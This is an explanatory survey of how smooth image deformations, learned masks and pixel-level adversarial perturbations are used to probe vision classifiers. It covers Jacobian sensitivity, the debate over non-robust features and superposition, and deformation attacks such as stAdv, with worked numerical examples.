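# Learned smooth image deformations as probes of vision models

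## What it means to probe a vision model with perturbations

A vision model takes an image and produces a label, a set of scores or another description of its contents. Engineers can read every number inside such a model and still not know which features of the image its answers depend on. One way to find out is to perturb the image, which means changing it slightly, running the model again and comparing the outputs. The best-known perturbations are faint patterns spread over all the pixels, which an algorithm adjusts until the model gives a wrong answer. Smooth deformations instead shift the content of the image a little, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet and stretched in places. Researchers can draw these deformations at random, fit them to a collection of images, or search for the ones to which a model is most sensitive. They disagree about whether deformations reveal more about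 a model than faint patterns do, and part of the disagreement is about definitions.

### Images, representations and the Jacobian

A greyscale image with d pixels is a list of d numbers. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values from 0 (white) to 1 (black). A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each list. Usually, as in *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018), the model computes a score for each label and the classifier returns the label with the highest score.

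A neural network turns pixels into scores through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the previous one. The numbers at a given layer are the network's representation of the image at that layer. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, treat the representation as a function f of the image, from d pixel values to m activations, so the same questions apply to an inner layer as to the final scores. *SmoothShift* (2026) shows why the inner layers are worth studying. It compared clean and attacked images in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The images looked alike, but their representations drifted further apart through successive layers of the image encoder, and the gap persisted in the language model.

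The Jacobian of f at an image x is the matrix J(x) of all its first derivatives. It has m rows and d columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which activation i changes as the value of pixel j rises. For a small step of size ε in a direction v,

f(x + εv) − f(x) ≈ ε J(x)v.

Sensitivity is the change in output per unit of input change. The sensitivity in the direction of a unit vector v is the length of J(x)v (its square is vᵀJᵀJv, where the matrix JᵀJ is known as the pullback metric). When the output is the probability of a single class, the Jacobian is a single row with one number per input value. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) defines a saliency map, a common way of showing which pixels matter to a decision, as this row.

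A Jacobian describes the model near one image only. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that the local geometry it captures varies drastically with the distance between the image and the training data. The Jacobian's linear approximation also may not hold for steps large enough to change a label. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed networks along straight paths away from an image and found significantly more non-linearity in an adversarial direction than in a random one, so the approximation is less reliable in the directions that interest an attacker. The only way to confirm the effect a derivative predicts is to apply the perturbation.

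### Small in value, small in position

A pixel-level adversarial perturbation is a small change r to an image x that can alter each pixel independently and that an algorithm optimizes to change the model's output. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posed the original problem of finding the smallest r for which the classifier gives x + r a chosen wrong label, while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. They measured size by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Much later work uses the L-infinity norm, the largest change at any single pixel, so a limit of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε at once. Typical limits, according to Alaifari and colleagues, are 0.1 to 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for ImageNet photographs.

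Small perturbations can be enough to make a vision model misclassify images. One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked had a test error of 1.64%, but perturbations with an average root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero.

A deformation instead moves the content of an image. A displacement field gives the distance and direction of movement at each position, and the new image takes its pixel values from the displaced positions. For example, a handwritten 1 might have a solid black stroke two pixels wide on a white background. If a deformation shifts the stroke one pixel to the right over four rows, one pixel in each of those rows goes from black to white and another from white to black, so eight pixels change by the full range. This change has an L-infinity size of 1 and an L2 size of √8, or about 2.8. A pattern that changes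 each of the image's 784 pixels by 0.1 has an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 0.1 × 28 = 2.8. The two changes have about the same L2 size, but the bend is ten times larger by the L-infinity norm and far outside the usual limits, even though a reader sees only a slightly crooked 1.

Alaifari and colleagues' deformations show the same mismatch. On one MNIST network, the deformations that changed the label had a maximum displacement of about 1.2 pixels on average, and a maximum change in pixel value of about 0.75. On two ImageNet networks, the displacement was about 0.6 pixels and the change in value was about 0.2. That change in value is about 25 times the usual limit, but the photographs did not look visibly different. Displacement is also an imperfect measure of visual change, because two different fields can produce the same image. For example, content in a blank area can move any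 distance without effect. Alaifari and colleagues therefore offer their norm only as a proxy.

### The perturbation family is a choice

A perturbation family is the set of changes that an analysis allows. All pixel changes below an L-infinity limit form one family, and all deformations built from a few basic displacement fields form another. The model doesn't determine which family to use, so the analyst has to choose. The consequences of that choice are visible even in a model with two pixels.

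Let the model's score be 3x₁ + x₂. Its Jacobian is the row (3, 1) at every image, so the linear approximation is exact.

| Allowed changes | Most sensitive direction | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Any change with L2 size 1 | (0.95, 0.32) | 3.16 |
| Any change with L-infinity size 1 | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Transfers from one pixel to the other, with L2 size 1 | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 |

With an L2 limit, the change that moves a linear model's score most is proportional to the weights, so it falls mostly on the pixels with the largest weights. An L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so every pixel changes by the full amount allowed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the rule for linear models of any size in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which is to change each pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. If the n weights have average magnitude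 m, the score moves by εmn. This grows with the number of pixels while the L-infinity size stays at ε, so invisible changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score.

Transfers are a crude stand-in for moving content. The strongest transfer lowers the second pixel, even though raising that pixel increases the score, because a transfer can raise the first pixel only by lowering the second. This result therefore does not show that the model favours a low value in the second pixel. Experiments confined to transfers also cannot distinguish this model from one with the score 4x₁ + 2x₂. The two respond identically to every transfer, but the second model's greatest response to a change of L2 size 1 is 4.47, compared with 3.16 for the first.

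Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani make the general point that using another family of perturbations "changes the scientific question" and that two models that agree under one family may disagree under another. The effect also occurs beyond toy models. Tausani and Muratore (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that differ greatly from a reference image while a chosen unit in the network keeps its response. Luminance and contrast changed most when they measured the difference in pixel values, whereas the changes were mainly in texture and pose when they measured it in the middle and late layers. A deformation family also has limits, since it has no effect within a region of uniform colour and cannot turn a red bus blue.

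### Fooling, measuring and explaining

Researchers use perturbations to fool a model, to measure its stability and to explain what it depends on. The algorithms overlap so much that papers often shift from one purpose to another, but each purpose has its own standard of success.

An attacker fools a model by getting a wrong answer on an image that a person would still label correctly, and needs no other evidence of success. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on the task of telling 3s from 7s. Perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

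Measuring stability requires a number for how much the output changes under a specified kind of perturbation. *DeepFool* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness at an image as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so one computation yields both an attack and a measurement. This measures the worst case, which can differ greatly from the typical case, so neither measurement can replace the other. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, and accuracy was still 51% even though the digits were hardly readable. Adversarial patterns with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (2021), Petrini, Favero and colleagues draw smooth deformations at random and explicitly distinguish this from searching for the worst one.

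Explanation is harder to define. A common form is the counterfactual explanation, which names a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, give the standard example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who is told that the bank would have granted the loan at £45,000. They point out that adversarial examples are computed the same way, by finding the closest input with a different output. In their view, the loan example differs because income means something to people and a single pixel does not, and "there can be no explanation without semantics". Making the change sparse does not turn an attack into an explanation, because attacks that alter one pixel also succeed and are just as baffling.

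Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects to the claim that the two are formally equivalent, because only adversarial examples must be misclassified. If a classifier were always right, it would have no adversarial examples, but a small change that turned a 3 into a 9 would still give a legitimate counterfactual. He also notes that some methods produce seemingly meaningful counterfactuals for images directly from pixels. In one of his digit examples, altering the lower-left line of a 6 changes the model's answer to 5, and a person can see why. In another, scattered dots around a 0 have the same effect for no visible reason.

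Both sides of the disagreement over definitions agree that the difference between explaining and attacking is semantic, and this point matters more than the disagreement when perturbations are used as probes. Goodfellow and colleagues studied a logistic regression that classifies 3s and 7s. The model has no hidden layers, and its optimal perturbation is the sign of its weights, so its sensitivity is fully known. They nevertheless report that the pattern is not readily recognizable as having to do with 3s and 7s. A person can therefore know everything about a model's sensitivity and still lack an explanation. Pixel patterns can still be meaningful, however. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that many networks yield for the same image, and recognizable features emerged, including the shape of a frog.

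### Two senses of "learned"

A "learned deformation" can be either learned from images or optimized against a model. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani learn a family of deformations from 500 training photographs and a stock of simple displacement fields, extracting the combinations of fields that account for most of the pixel change in those photographs. This step uses no vision model, so the resulting family contains no information about any classifier. The algorithm of Alaifari and colleagues optimizes a deformation against a model. It starts from one image, uses the model's gradient to choose a small displacement field, and repeats until the label changes. The result contains information about the model, mixed with the peculiarities of that image.

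Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani do both. They first fit the family to images, then search it for directions that separate one group of models from another. The smoothness of the final deformations comes from the family, and only their selection comes from the models. Calling the deformations "learned" without saying in which sense hides this difference.

### From sensitivity to dependence

A model depends on a property of the image if changing that property alters the model's output predictably, including on images that weren't used to find the property. The idea goes back to David Lewis's account of causal dependence, which Freiesleben summarizes as one event depending on another if it would not have occurred without the other. Model dependence also requires the effect to be regular. Suppose a 7 is classified as a 1 when its bar tilts by two degrees. That result describes a single image, whereas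 a claim that the model depends on the tilt predicts that tilting the bar will lower the score for 7 on other images too, so tests on new 7s can refute it.

A large derivative at one image is not nearly enough to show that a model depends on a given feature. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) describes attacks in which a small perturbation changes the gradient's direction, and with it the ranking of important features, without changing the prediction. Showing dependence requires testing finite perturbations on new images, with the direction of the effect stated beforehand.

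Probing a model with perturbations also requires comparisons. A model's output may change simply because the image changed a lot, so a fair test compares the chosen perturbation with others of equal size. *FlyHack* (2026) is a good example. It studied networks that detect motion, some of them built on the wiring of the fly's visual system, and compared each attack that reversed a network's response with random noise of the same amplitude, which reversed none in 660 draws. It also compared each attack with a plain pattern moving the opposite way, to measure how much the optimization had gained over an obvious stimulus.

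Deformation experiments also need a check on interpolation, because shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel requires estimating values between neighbouring pixels. Petrini and colleagues found that the interpolation method affected their measurements for very small warps, but not once the displacement reached about one pixel. Below that size, an apparent effect of shape may come from how the software resamples the image.

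Testing a perturbation on other models shows whether they share the dependence. The size of the perturbation affects this result too. When *FlyHack* scaled each perturbation to the smallest amplitude that worked on its source model, attacks transferred less often among the fly-based networks (0.15) than among conventional networks of the same size (0.29). At one fixed amplitude, attacks transferred more often among the fly-based networks (0.61) than among the conventional ones (0.50).

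## Why unconstrained pixel changes make poor explanations

A pixel-level adversarial perturbation shows that a model's answer can change. Critics say it rarely shows what the answer depends on, because the pattern spreads over the whole image, has no content a person can describe, and may exploit behaviour that natural images never trigger. The evidence for these three claims is uneven, and the last is in dispute.

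### Spread, content and unnatural behaviour

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, to explain the problem of spread. Its gradient is w at every image, so a gradient map marks the same pixels whether the picture shows a robin or an empty sky. A deep network's gradient varies between images, but it is also often large in irrelevant regions. This happens because the gradient measures the effect of raising or lowering any pixel, regardless of what it shows. If the only allowed change is to fade pixels towards black, by multiplying each by a number between 0 and 1, the derivative for pixel i becomes wᵢxᵢ instead of wᵢ. It is then large only where the model has a large weight and the pixel isn't already black. Spread is still the weakest premise in the case against unconstrained changes, because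 one-pixel attacks are baffling even though they aren't spread out.

Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model will respond to certain inputs, and they measure its faithfulness by how often the prediction fails. "Rotating the picture by up to 15 degrees leaves the answer unchanged" is such a rule, and anyone can apply it to a new picture. An adversarial pattern also yields a rule, that adding these particular numbers to this image changes the answer. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, stating that rule requires listing all 150,528 numbers. The rule also does not indicate which other patterns would work.

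Training constrains a network only on images like those in its training set. The network can respond to other images in ways that nobody intended, and an optimizer that is free to change every pixel can easily find such images. Fong and Vedaldi call these responses artifacts, and note that the images that trigger them would almost never occur in normal use. A pattern that works only for this reason shows something true about the model as a mathematical function, but little about how the model classifies ordinary photographs.

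### Learning a mask instead of a pattern

Fong and Vedaldi ran into this problem with a method that adds nothing to the image. They wanted to find the part of a picture responsible for a classification, so they learned a mask that assigns each pixel a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep). Deleting a pixel meant replacing it with a constant colour, noise or a blurred version of its surroundings. They optimized the mask to delete as little as possible while sharply lowering the target class's score.

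Every value in such a mask has a plain meaning, yet the first results were again adversarial patterns. One mask had structured swirls along the rim of a cup. Another, for a picture of a pole against the sky, left the pole in place and added sharp artificial shapes to the sky. Changing what the values do to the image therefore does not solve the problem, which comes from the freedom to set each pixel independently.

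Fong and Vedaldi randomly shifted the image by up to three pixels during optimization, so that a mask that depended on exact alignment would fail. They also made the mask smooth. They learned it on a 28 × 28 grid, enlarged it eightfold, and added a total-variation penalty, which penalizes differences between neighbouring mask values. The coarse grid alone cuts the number of free values from 50,176 to 784. They argued that fine structure lets a mask adapt to a network's artifacts, and that a simple, regular mask is closer to changes that occur naturally. They then tested the masks by editing the picture. In one photograph of a truck, blurring the rear bumper, which a rival method had highlighted, raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box chosen from the learned mask lowered it substantially.

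With these penalties, the method added up the model's score, the mask's size and its roughness, each with a weight the analyst chose. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that these quantities have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to tell which is right.

Their replacement fixes the area of the mask in advance, for example at 10% of the image, and searches only among masks that are smooth by construction, so only the score is left to optimize. To enforce the area, the algorithm sorts the mask values and penalizes their distance from a list that, for a 10% mask, is 90% zeros followed by 10% ones. They set the penalty's weight so high that the constraint holds almost exactly and the weight's precise value hardly matters.

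To guarantee smoothness they start from a coarse auxiliary mask a and spread each of its values over the surrounding pixels with a kernel k, a bump that equals 1 at its centre:

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) a(v).

Suppose a one-dimensional auxiliary mask is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the kernel is 0.5, 1, 0.5. Ordinary smoothing by averaging gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, so no pixel is fully kept any more. Taking the maximum instead gives 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, which preserves the peak. Fong and colleagues prove that the resulting mask never changes faster from pixel to pixel than the kernel does.

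An extremal perturbation is the smallest smooth mask that keeps the score at a chosen level while the rest of the image is blurred. It is more informative than a single successful mask because it implies that every smaller smooth mask fails, but only if the optimizer has found the best mask for each area. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. On 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, larger masks up to the extremal one never scored lower than smaller ones, so evidence mostly accumulated as the area grew.

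Fong and colleagues also checked that the masks depend on the model. When they progressively randomized a network's weights, the masks changed markedly, which is not true of every saliency method. They then tested whether the highest point of a map falls on the right object in PASCAL VOC photographs. With the network VGG16, their masks scored 88.0%, against 86.6% for the popular method Grad-CAM and 69.6% for always choosing the centre. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored higher, 90.4% to 88.9%. This test measures agreement with human labels, so a faithful map of a model that relied on the background would score badly.

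### Smoothness without interpretability

If smoothness makes masks readable, it might also make adversarial noise readable. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, built an attack that tests this, although their aim was to make perturbations that stay invisible even when software magnifies them. Ordinary adversarial noise becomes visible when magnified because it leaves grain in areas such as a clear sky, where a photograph has none.

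Their attack treats the pixels as nodes of a graph. The link between pixels i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ that is large when the two are close together and similar in colour. Given a free perturbation z, the algorithm computes a smoothed perturbation r by minimizing

(α/2) Σ wᵢⱼ |r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ|² + (1 − α) |r − z|²,

where r̂ is r rescaled by the total weight of each pixel's links. The first term makes r similar at strongly linked pixels, and the second keeps it close to z. Two neighbouring pixels of sky have a strong link, so they must change together. A pixel of sky and a pixel of roof have a weak link, so r can jump at the roofline. The smoothing is a linear operation with an exact solution, and the attack applies it at every step while it adjusts z to change the label. Zhang and colleagues considered a mere penalty on roughness but rejected it, because links reach only nearby pixels and smoothness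 would take many steps to spread across the image.

The smoothed attack succeeded as often as the unsmoothed version, with less distortion, so this kind of smoothness did little to stop the optimizer from finding a change that fools the network. It also didn't make the change meaningful. A faint brightening along the outline of a cloud is smooth, but a viewer can't tell from it why the label changed. A smooth mask is easier to interpret because its values describe an operation on visible content, and a viewer can see that the dog's nose has gone. Displacement fields share this advantage because a viewer can say that an ear has moved to the left, and smoothness only keeps that description short.

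### The objection from non-robust features

The most serious objection to restricting perturbations is that the noise-like patterns may be what the model uses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in an allowed set. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on natural images, but a small perturbation can reverse the correlation. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it does not favor features that people can see.

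They tested this with training sets whose labels look wrong to a person. They gave each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, a small adversarial perturbation that made a standard network assign it a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat", although only the perturbation was cat-like. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

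| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new labels fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because every dog in that training set had the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shape of a dog would have given that wrong label to dogs in the test set. The trained network could score 43.7% only by learning patterns in the perturbations that also occur in natural photographs.

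Ilyas and colleagues also argue that interpretability methods that favor tidy explanations hide predictive features the model relies on. They refer to Fong and Vedaldi's line of work only in general terms, but the criticism applies to both smooth masks and smooth deformations. If a model identifies cats partly by a faint texture that no smooth deformation can isolate, a study that uses only smooth deformations will miss the texture's role.

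Later work narrows the claim but does not overturn it. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. They then asked how many adversarial perturbations use features of this kind. For each attacked network, they trained four others that differed only in their random starting weights, and measured how far the perturbation shifted the four networks' average output. They reasoned that networks trained on the same data learn the same features, so a perturbation that affects only one network exploits a quirk of that network. At a limit of 3/255 per pixel, 39.6% of successful attacks on a standard network had less than a tenth of the effect on the other four that a real change of class would have. At 8/255, 0.2% did.

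Perturbations that exploit quirks also behave differently. When Crawford and colleagues deliberately built perturbations that did not transfer, small rotations, crops and colour changes restored the original label in about 86% of cases, and networks trained on the relabelled images were about as accurate as guessing. The premise about unnatural behaviour holds for many of the weakest attacks, but for stronger attacks, which are the usual kind, the evidence favours Ilyas and colleagues.

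*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) suggests that non-robust features are a poor general description of images. It measured how useful robust and non-robust features are in four ways of learning from images, one of which was ordinary training with labels, and scored each kind of feature by its worst result. On CIFAR-10 robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307, although the two had seemed about equally useful in labelled training alone. This finding doesn't help someone who is probing a classifier trained with labels, because that classifier may still depend on non-robust features.

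Some of these patterns may be tied to visible features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are only artifacts of the dataset from those that are entangled with robust ones. An entangled feature responds to a tiny pattern that looks meaningless alone but accompanies something visible, such as a characteristic texture on an animal's coat. Deforming the visible part might then indirectly reveal that the model depends on the pattern, but this would not work for a dataset artifact.

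### Interference between superposed features

Two recent accounts propose an internal cause based on superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Because of this overlap, active features interfere slightly with each other. Natural images activate few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can increase it by activating many together.

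Suppose a target feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each, and an attacker can raise each feature's input by at most 0.1. Raising the target's input adds 0.1 to its reading, while raising the other 100 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Most of the effect therefore comes from features related to the target only by this small overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) gives this as the reason adversarial patterns look like noise.

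Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs to make it robust, reduced superposition. They also studied a full-sized network, ResNet18, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few learned features. A strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker, one-step attack barely changed it. Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, so these figures are consistent with the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability but do not show how much of the vulnerability it causes.

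Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which first appeared in October 2025, make a more exact prediction. Their synthetic network is linear. It compresses the input with a matrix W and then scores class c by comparing the result with a vector w_c. To move the answer from class j to class k with the smallest L2 change, the best perturbation is proportional to

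Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

They compared this direction with the perturbations that a standard attack algorithm found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Some of this agreement is expected, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and the attack follows gradients.

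Their other tests provide stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. Attacks transferred between networks in 5% of cases when the input features were independent, and in 98% when strong correlations forced the networks into the same arrangement.

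Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a bottleneck before the final scores of vision transformers, a common type of image network. They used the class vectors alone to predict how an attack on one class would change the scores of uninvolved classes. On CIFAR-10, the predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.89 with a 2-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a 10-dimensional one. The narrowest bottleneck also cut accuracy on clean images from about 89% to 59%, so the best predictions were for rather poor classifiers. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

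Ilyas and colleagues hold that an adversarial pattern contains a predictive property of images. On the superposition view, the pattern may instead contain fragments of many properties that the model uses, combined in a way that no natural image combines them. Gorton and Lewis argue that this also explains why networks learn from the relabelled pictures, since the fragments are still useful. On both views the pattern contains information about the model, but under superposition a person would have to separate the fragments before they could interpret it.

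### Robust features and low spatial frequencies

Some researchers distinguish robust from non-robust features by spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, such as the overall shading of a face, and high frequencies are fine detail and grain. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness*, observe that natural images have much more energy at low frequencies, so a perturbation of a given size overwhelms fine detail first. They scored eight well-known networks by how much each relied on low frequencies, and the score correlated with the error that adversarial perturbations caused. The fuller account, *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024), adds that low frequencies alone are not enough for high accuracy.

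Training experiments provide similar evidence. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) trained a ResNet18 on versions of the STL10 photographs in which only the low or only the high frequencies matched the label, with the rest taken from other pictures at random. Both versions allowed high accuracy on the training images, but the network that learned from low frequencies generalized better and was more robust, while the one that learned from high frequencies generalized poorly. In the relabelling experiment, however, non-robust features generalized well, so "non-robust" and "high-frequency" cannot mean quite the same thing.

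*Natural Jammers* (2026) suggests that location matters as well. It tested a standard ResNet-50 on images with high frequencies removed. On one set of images, a moderately strong filter reduced accuracy only from 100% to 85.1%, but certain other predictions depended entirely on high-frequency patterns, and on where in the image those patterns lay. The effect of removing high frequencies also varies by dataset. *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (2026) studied networks that outline regions in medical images. Removing high frequencies from the internal representation did severe damage on one dataset and much less on another, for all three architectures.

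The frequency argument does not show that smooth deformations pick out robust features, and smooth warps can fool classifiers. To first order, a small displacement changes each pixel by the local slope of the image times the distance moved, so the change is largest at sharp edges and fine textures. A smooth displacement field can therefore cause a high-frequency change in the pixels. It can also shift a pattern whose effect depends on its location.

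### What a restricted family can answer

Defenders of a restricted family of deformations can reply that it answers a narrower question, namely which deformation in the family the model is most sensitive to. That answer can be correct even if the model also depends on a faint texture. Ilyas and colleagues' definition has a similar limit. A feature is robust only relative to a chosen set of perturbations, so one that survives small pixel changes may fail under a small warp.

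Such a study is incomplete, but the analyst can estimate how much of the model's sensitivity it misses. In the earlier two-pixel model with the score 3x₁ + x₂, the squared sensitivity is 10 over all directions and 2 for transfers between pixels, so transfers capture 20% of it. For 4x₁ + 2x₂, which responds identically to every transfer, the share is 2 out of 20, or 10%. The same calculation works for a deformation family at any image where the analyst can compute the Jacobian. It covers only very small steps and depends on how one measures pixel change, but a low share suggests that much of the model's sensitivity is to changes outside the family.

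If no deformation in the family changes a model's answer, that is only weak evidence about what the model uses, because it may depend on colour, texture or a pattern that no one has described. Ilyas and colleagues say that explanations of standard models cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as those models use non-robust features. They propose building human preferences into training, which is one reason for the interest in robust models, whose perturbations look more coherent. A defender of restricted families can accept this conclusion for complete explanations and still claim that a partial one is faithful within its limits.

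## Deforming an image to change a model's output

A deformation with displacement field t sets the value at each pixel position s to the original image's value at s + t(s). The field points to where each value comes from, so the visible content moves the opposite way. If t is one pixel to the right everywhere, each pixel takes the value of its right-hand neighbour and the picture shifts left.

### Sampling between pixels

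The position s + t(s) usually falls between pixels. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, use bilinear interpolation, which averages the four surrounding pixels and gives the nearer ones more weight. For a sampling position (u, v), the new value is

x′ = Σ x_q (1 − |u − u_q|)(1 − |v − v_q|),

where the sum runs over the four pixels q. Suppose the position lies 0.3 of a pixel to the right of one pixel and 0.6 below it. That pixel has weight 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the one to its right has 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The two pixels below them have weights 0.42 and 0.18. The weights sum to 1, so the new value always lies between the lowest and highest of the four. A warp therefore always gives a valid image, as Alaifari and colleagues point out, whereas adding numbers to pixels can push them out of range.

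The new pixel value changes continuously with the sampling position because the weights do. While the position stays between the same four pixels, the value's horizontal rate of change is a weighted average of the differences between the right-hand and left-hand pixels. By the chain rule, multiplying this rate by the derivative of the model's output with respect to that pixel value gives the effect of the displacement on the output. An optimizer can then use these gradients to improve the whole field. If the software instead rounded each position to the nearest pixel, a tiny displacement would change nothing and the gradient would be zero.

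### What a small warp changes

If the image is a smooth function of position, a Taylor expansion around s gives x(s + t(s)) as x(s), plus the image's slope times the displacement, plus terms that shrink with the square of the displacement. For small displacements,

x(s + t(s)) ≈ x(s) + ∇x(s)·t(s).

The second term is zero where the image is flat. It is also zero when the displacement runs along an edge, because only movement across the edge changes the value.

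The row of pixels below shows the effect. It goes from white (0) to black (1) through one grey pixel and continues in black on the right. The displacement is 0.2 pixels everywhere, so each new value is 0.8 times the pixel's old value plus 0.2 times its right-hand neighbour's. The slope at each pixel is half the difference between its two neighbours' values.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
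| Original value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Predicted change | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Actual change | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Every pixel has the same displacement, but only those at the edge change. Halving the height of the edge would halve every change.

The prediction is wrong at pixels 3 and 5 because interpolation puts a kink in the image at each pixel. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, give the exact change for a shift of less than one pixel along one axis:

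t × slope + ½|t| × (x_{p+1} − 2x_p + x_{p−1}).

The bracket is 0.5 at pixel 3 and −0.5 at pixel 5, which adds 0.05 to the first prediction and subtracts 0.05 from the second. A smaller warp doesn't solve the problem, because the extra term shrinks only as fast as the main one.

The kink also means that the effects of separate warps do not always add up. If a rotation moves a sampling position 0.1 pixels to the right and a translation moves it 0.1 pixels to the left, the position stays where it was, but the two |t| terms calculated separately add instead of cancelling. Bounja and Sakat tested this on 256 photographs by predicting whether each of 16,384 transformations would change the label. Adding the separate effects gave the wrong prediction in 11.97% of cases, and calculating the joint effect only reduced this to 10.23%. Measuring the response to a small step in the combined direction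 did slightly better, at 10.00%.

For a model's score f on a greyscale image, the first-order change under a warp is

Σ_s (∂f/∂x_s) ∇x(s)·t(s).

The factor that multiplies t(s) is the score's deformation gradient at s. It is large only where the score is sensitive to the pixel's value and the image has contrast. *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients* (Xia and Li, 2020) proves a related bound for the training loss, whose gradient with respect to the deformation field is at most a constant times its gradient with respect to the pixels. A model that responds weakly to all small pixel changes must therefore respond weakly to small warps, but the converse does not hold.

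### stAdv: a penalty on uneven movement

In 2018 two groups published algorithms that search for a deformation that changes a classifier's answer. Xiao and colleagues' algorithm, stAdv, gives every pixel its own displacement and minimizes

L_adv + λ L_flow.

L_adv is the highest score of any other class minus the score of a chosen wrong class, and it stops falling once the wrong class is ahead. L_flow is the total variation of the displacement field t, the sum of |t(p) − t(q)| over all pairs of neighbouring pixels p and q. The weight λ was 0.05 in the main experiments. A general-purpose optimizer adjusted all the displacements together.

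Total variation penalizes only differences in movement, so shifting the whole image adds no penalty. It also doesn't distinguish gradual changes from abrupt ones. If the displacement along a row rises from 0 to 1 pixel, the penalty is 1 whether the rise takes one step or ten.

stAdv made three MNIST networks with about 99% accuracy output the chosen wrong label for at least 99.95% of images. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the rates were 99.56% and 98.84%. The displacements were concentrated along edges, as the first-order formula predicts. In a photograph of a mountain bike with other objects in it, nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike.

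Xiao and colleagues report root-mean-square displacements of 0.052 for MNIST, 0.0028 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0002 for larger photographs, but do not state the unit. It is probably not pixels, because a shift of 0.0002 pixels would change a photograph by much less than one grey level even at the sharpest edge.

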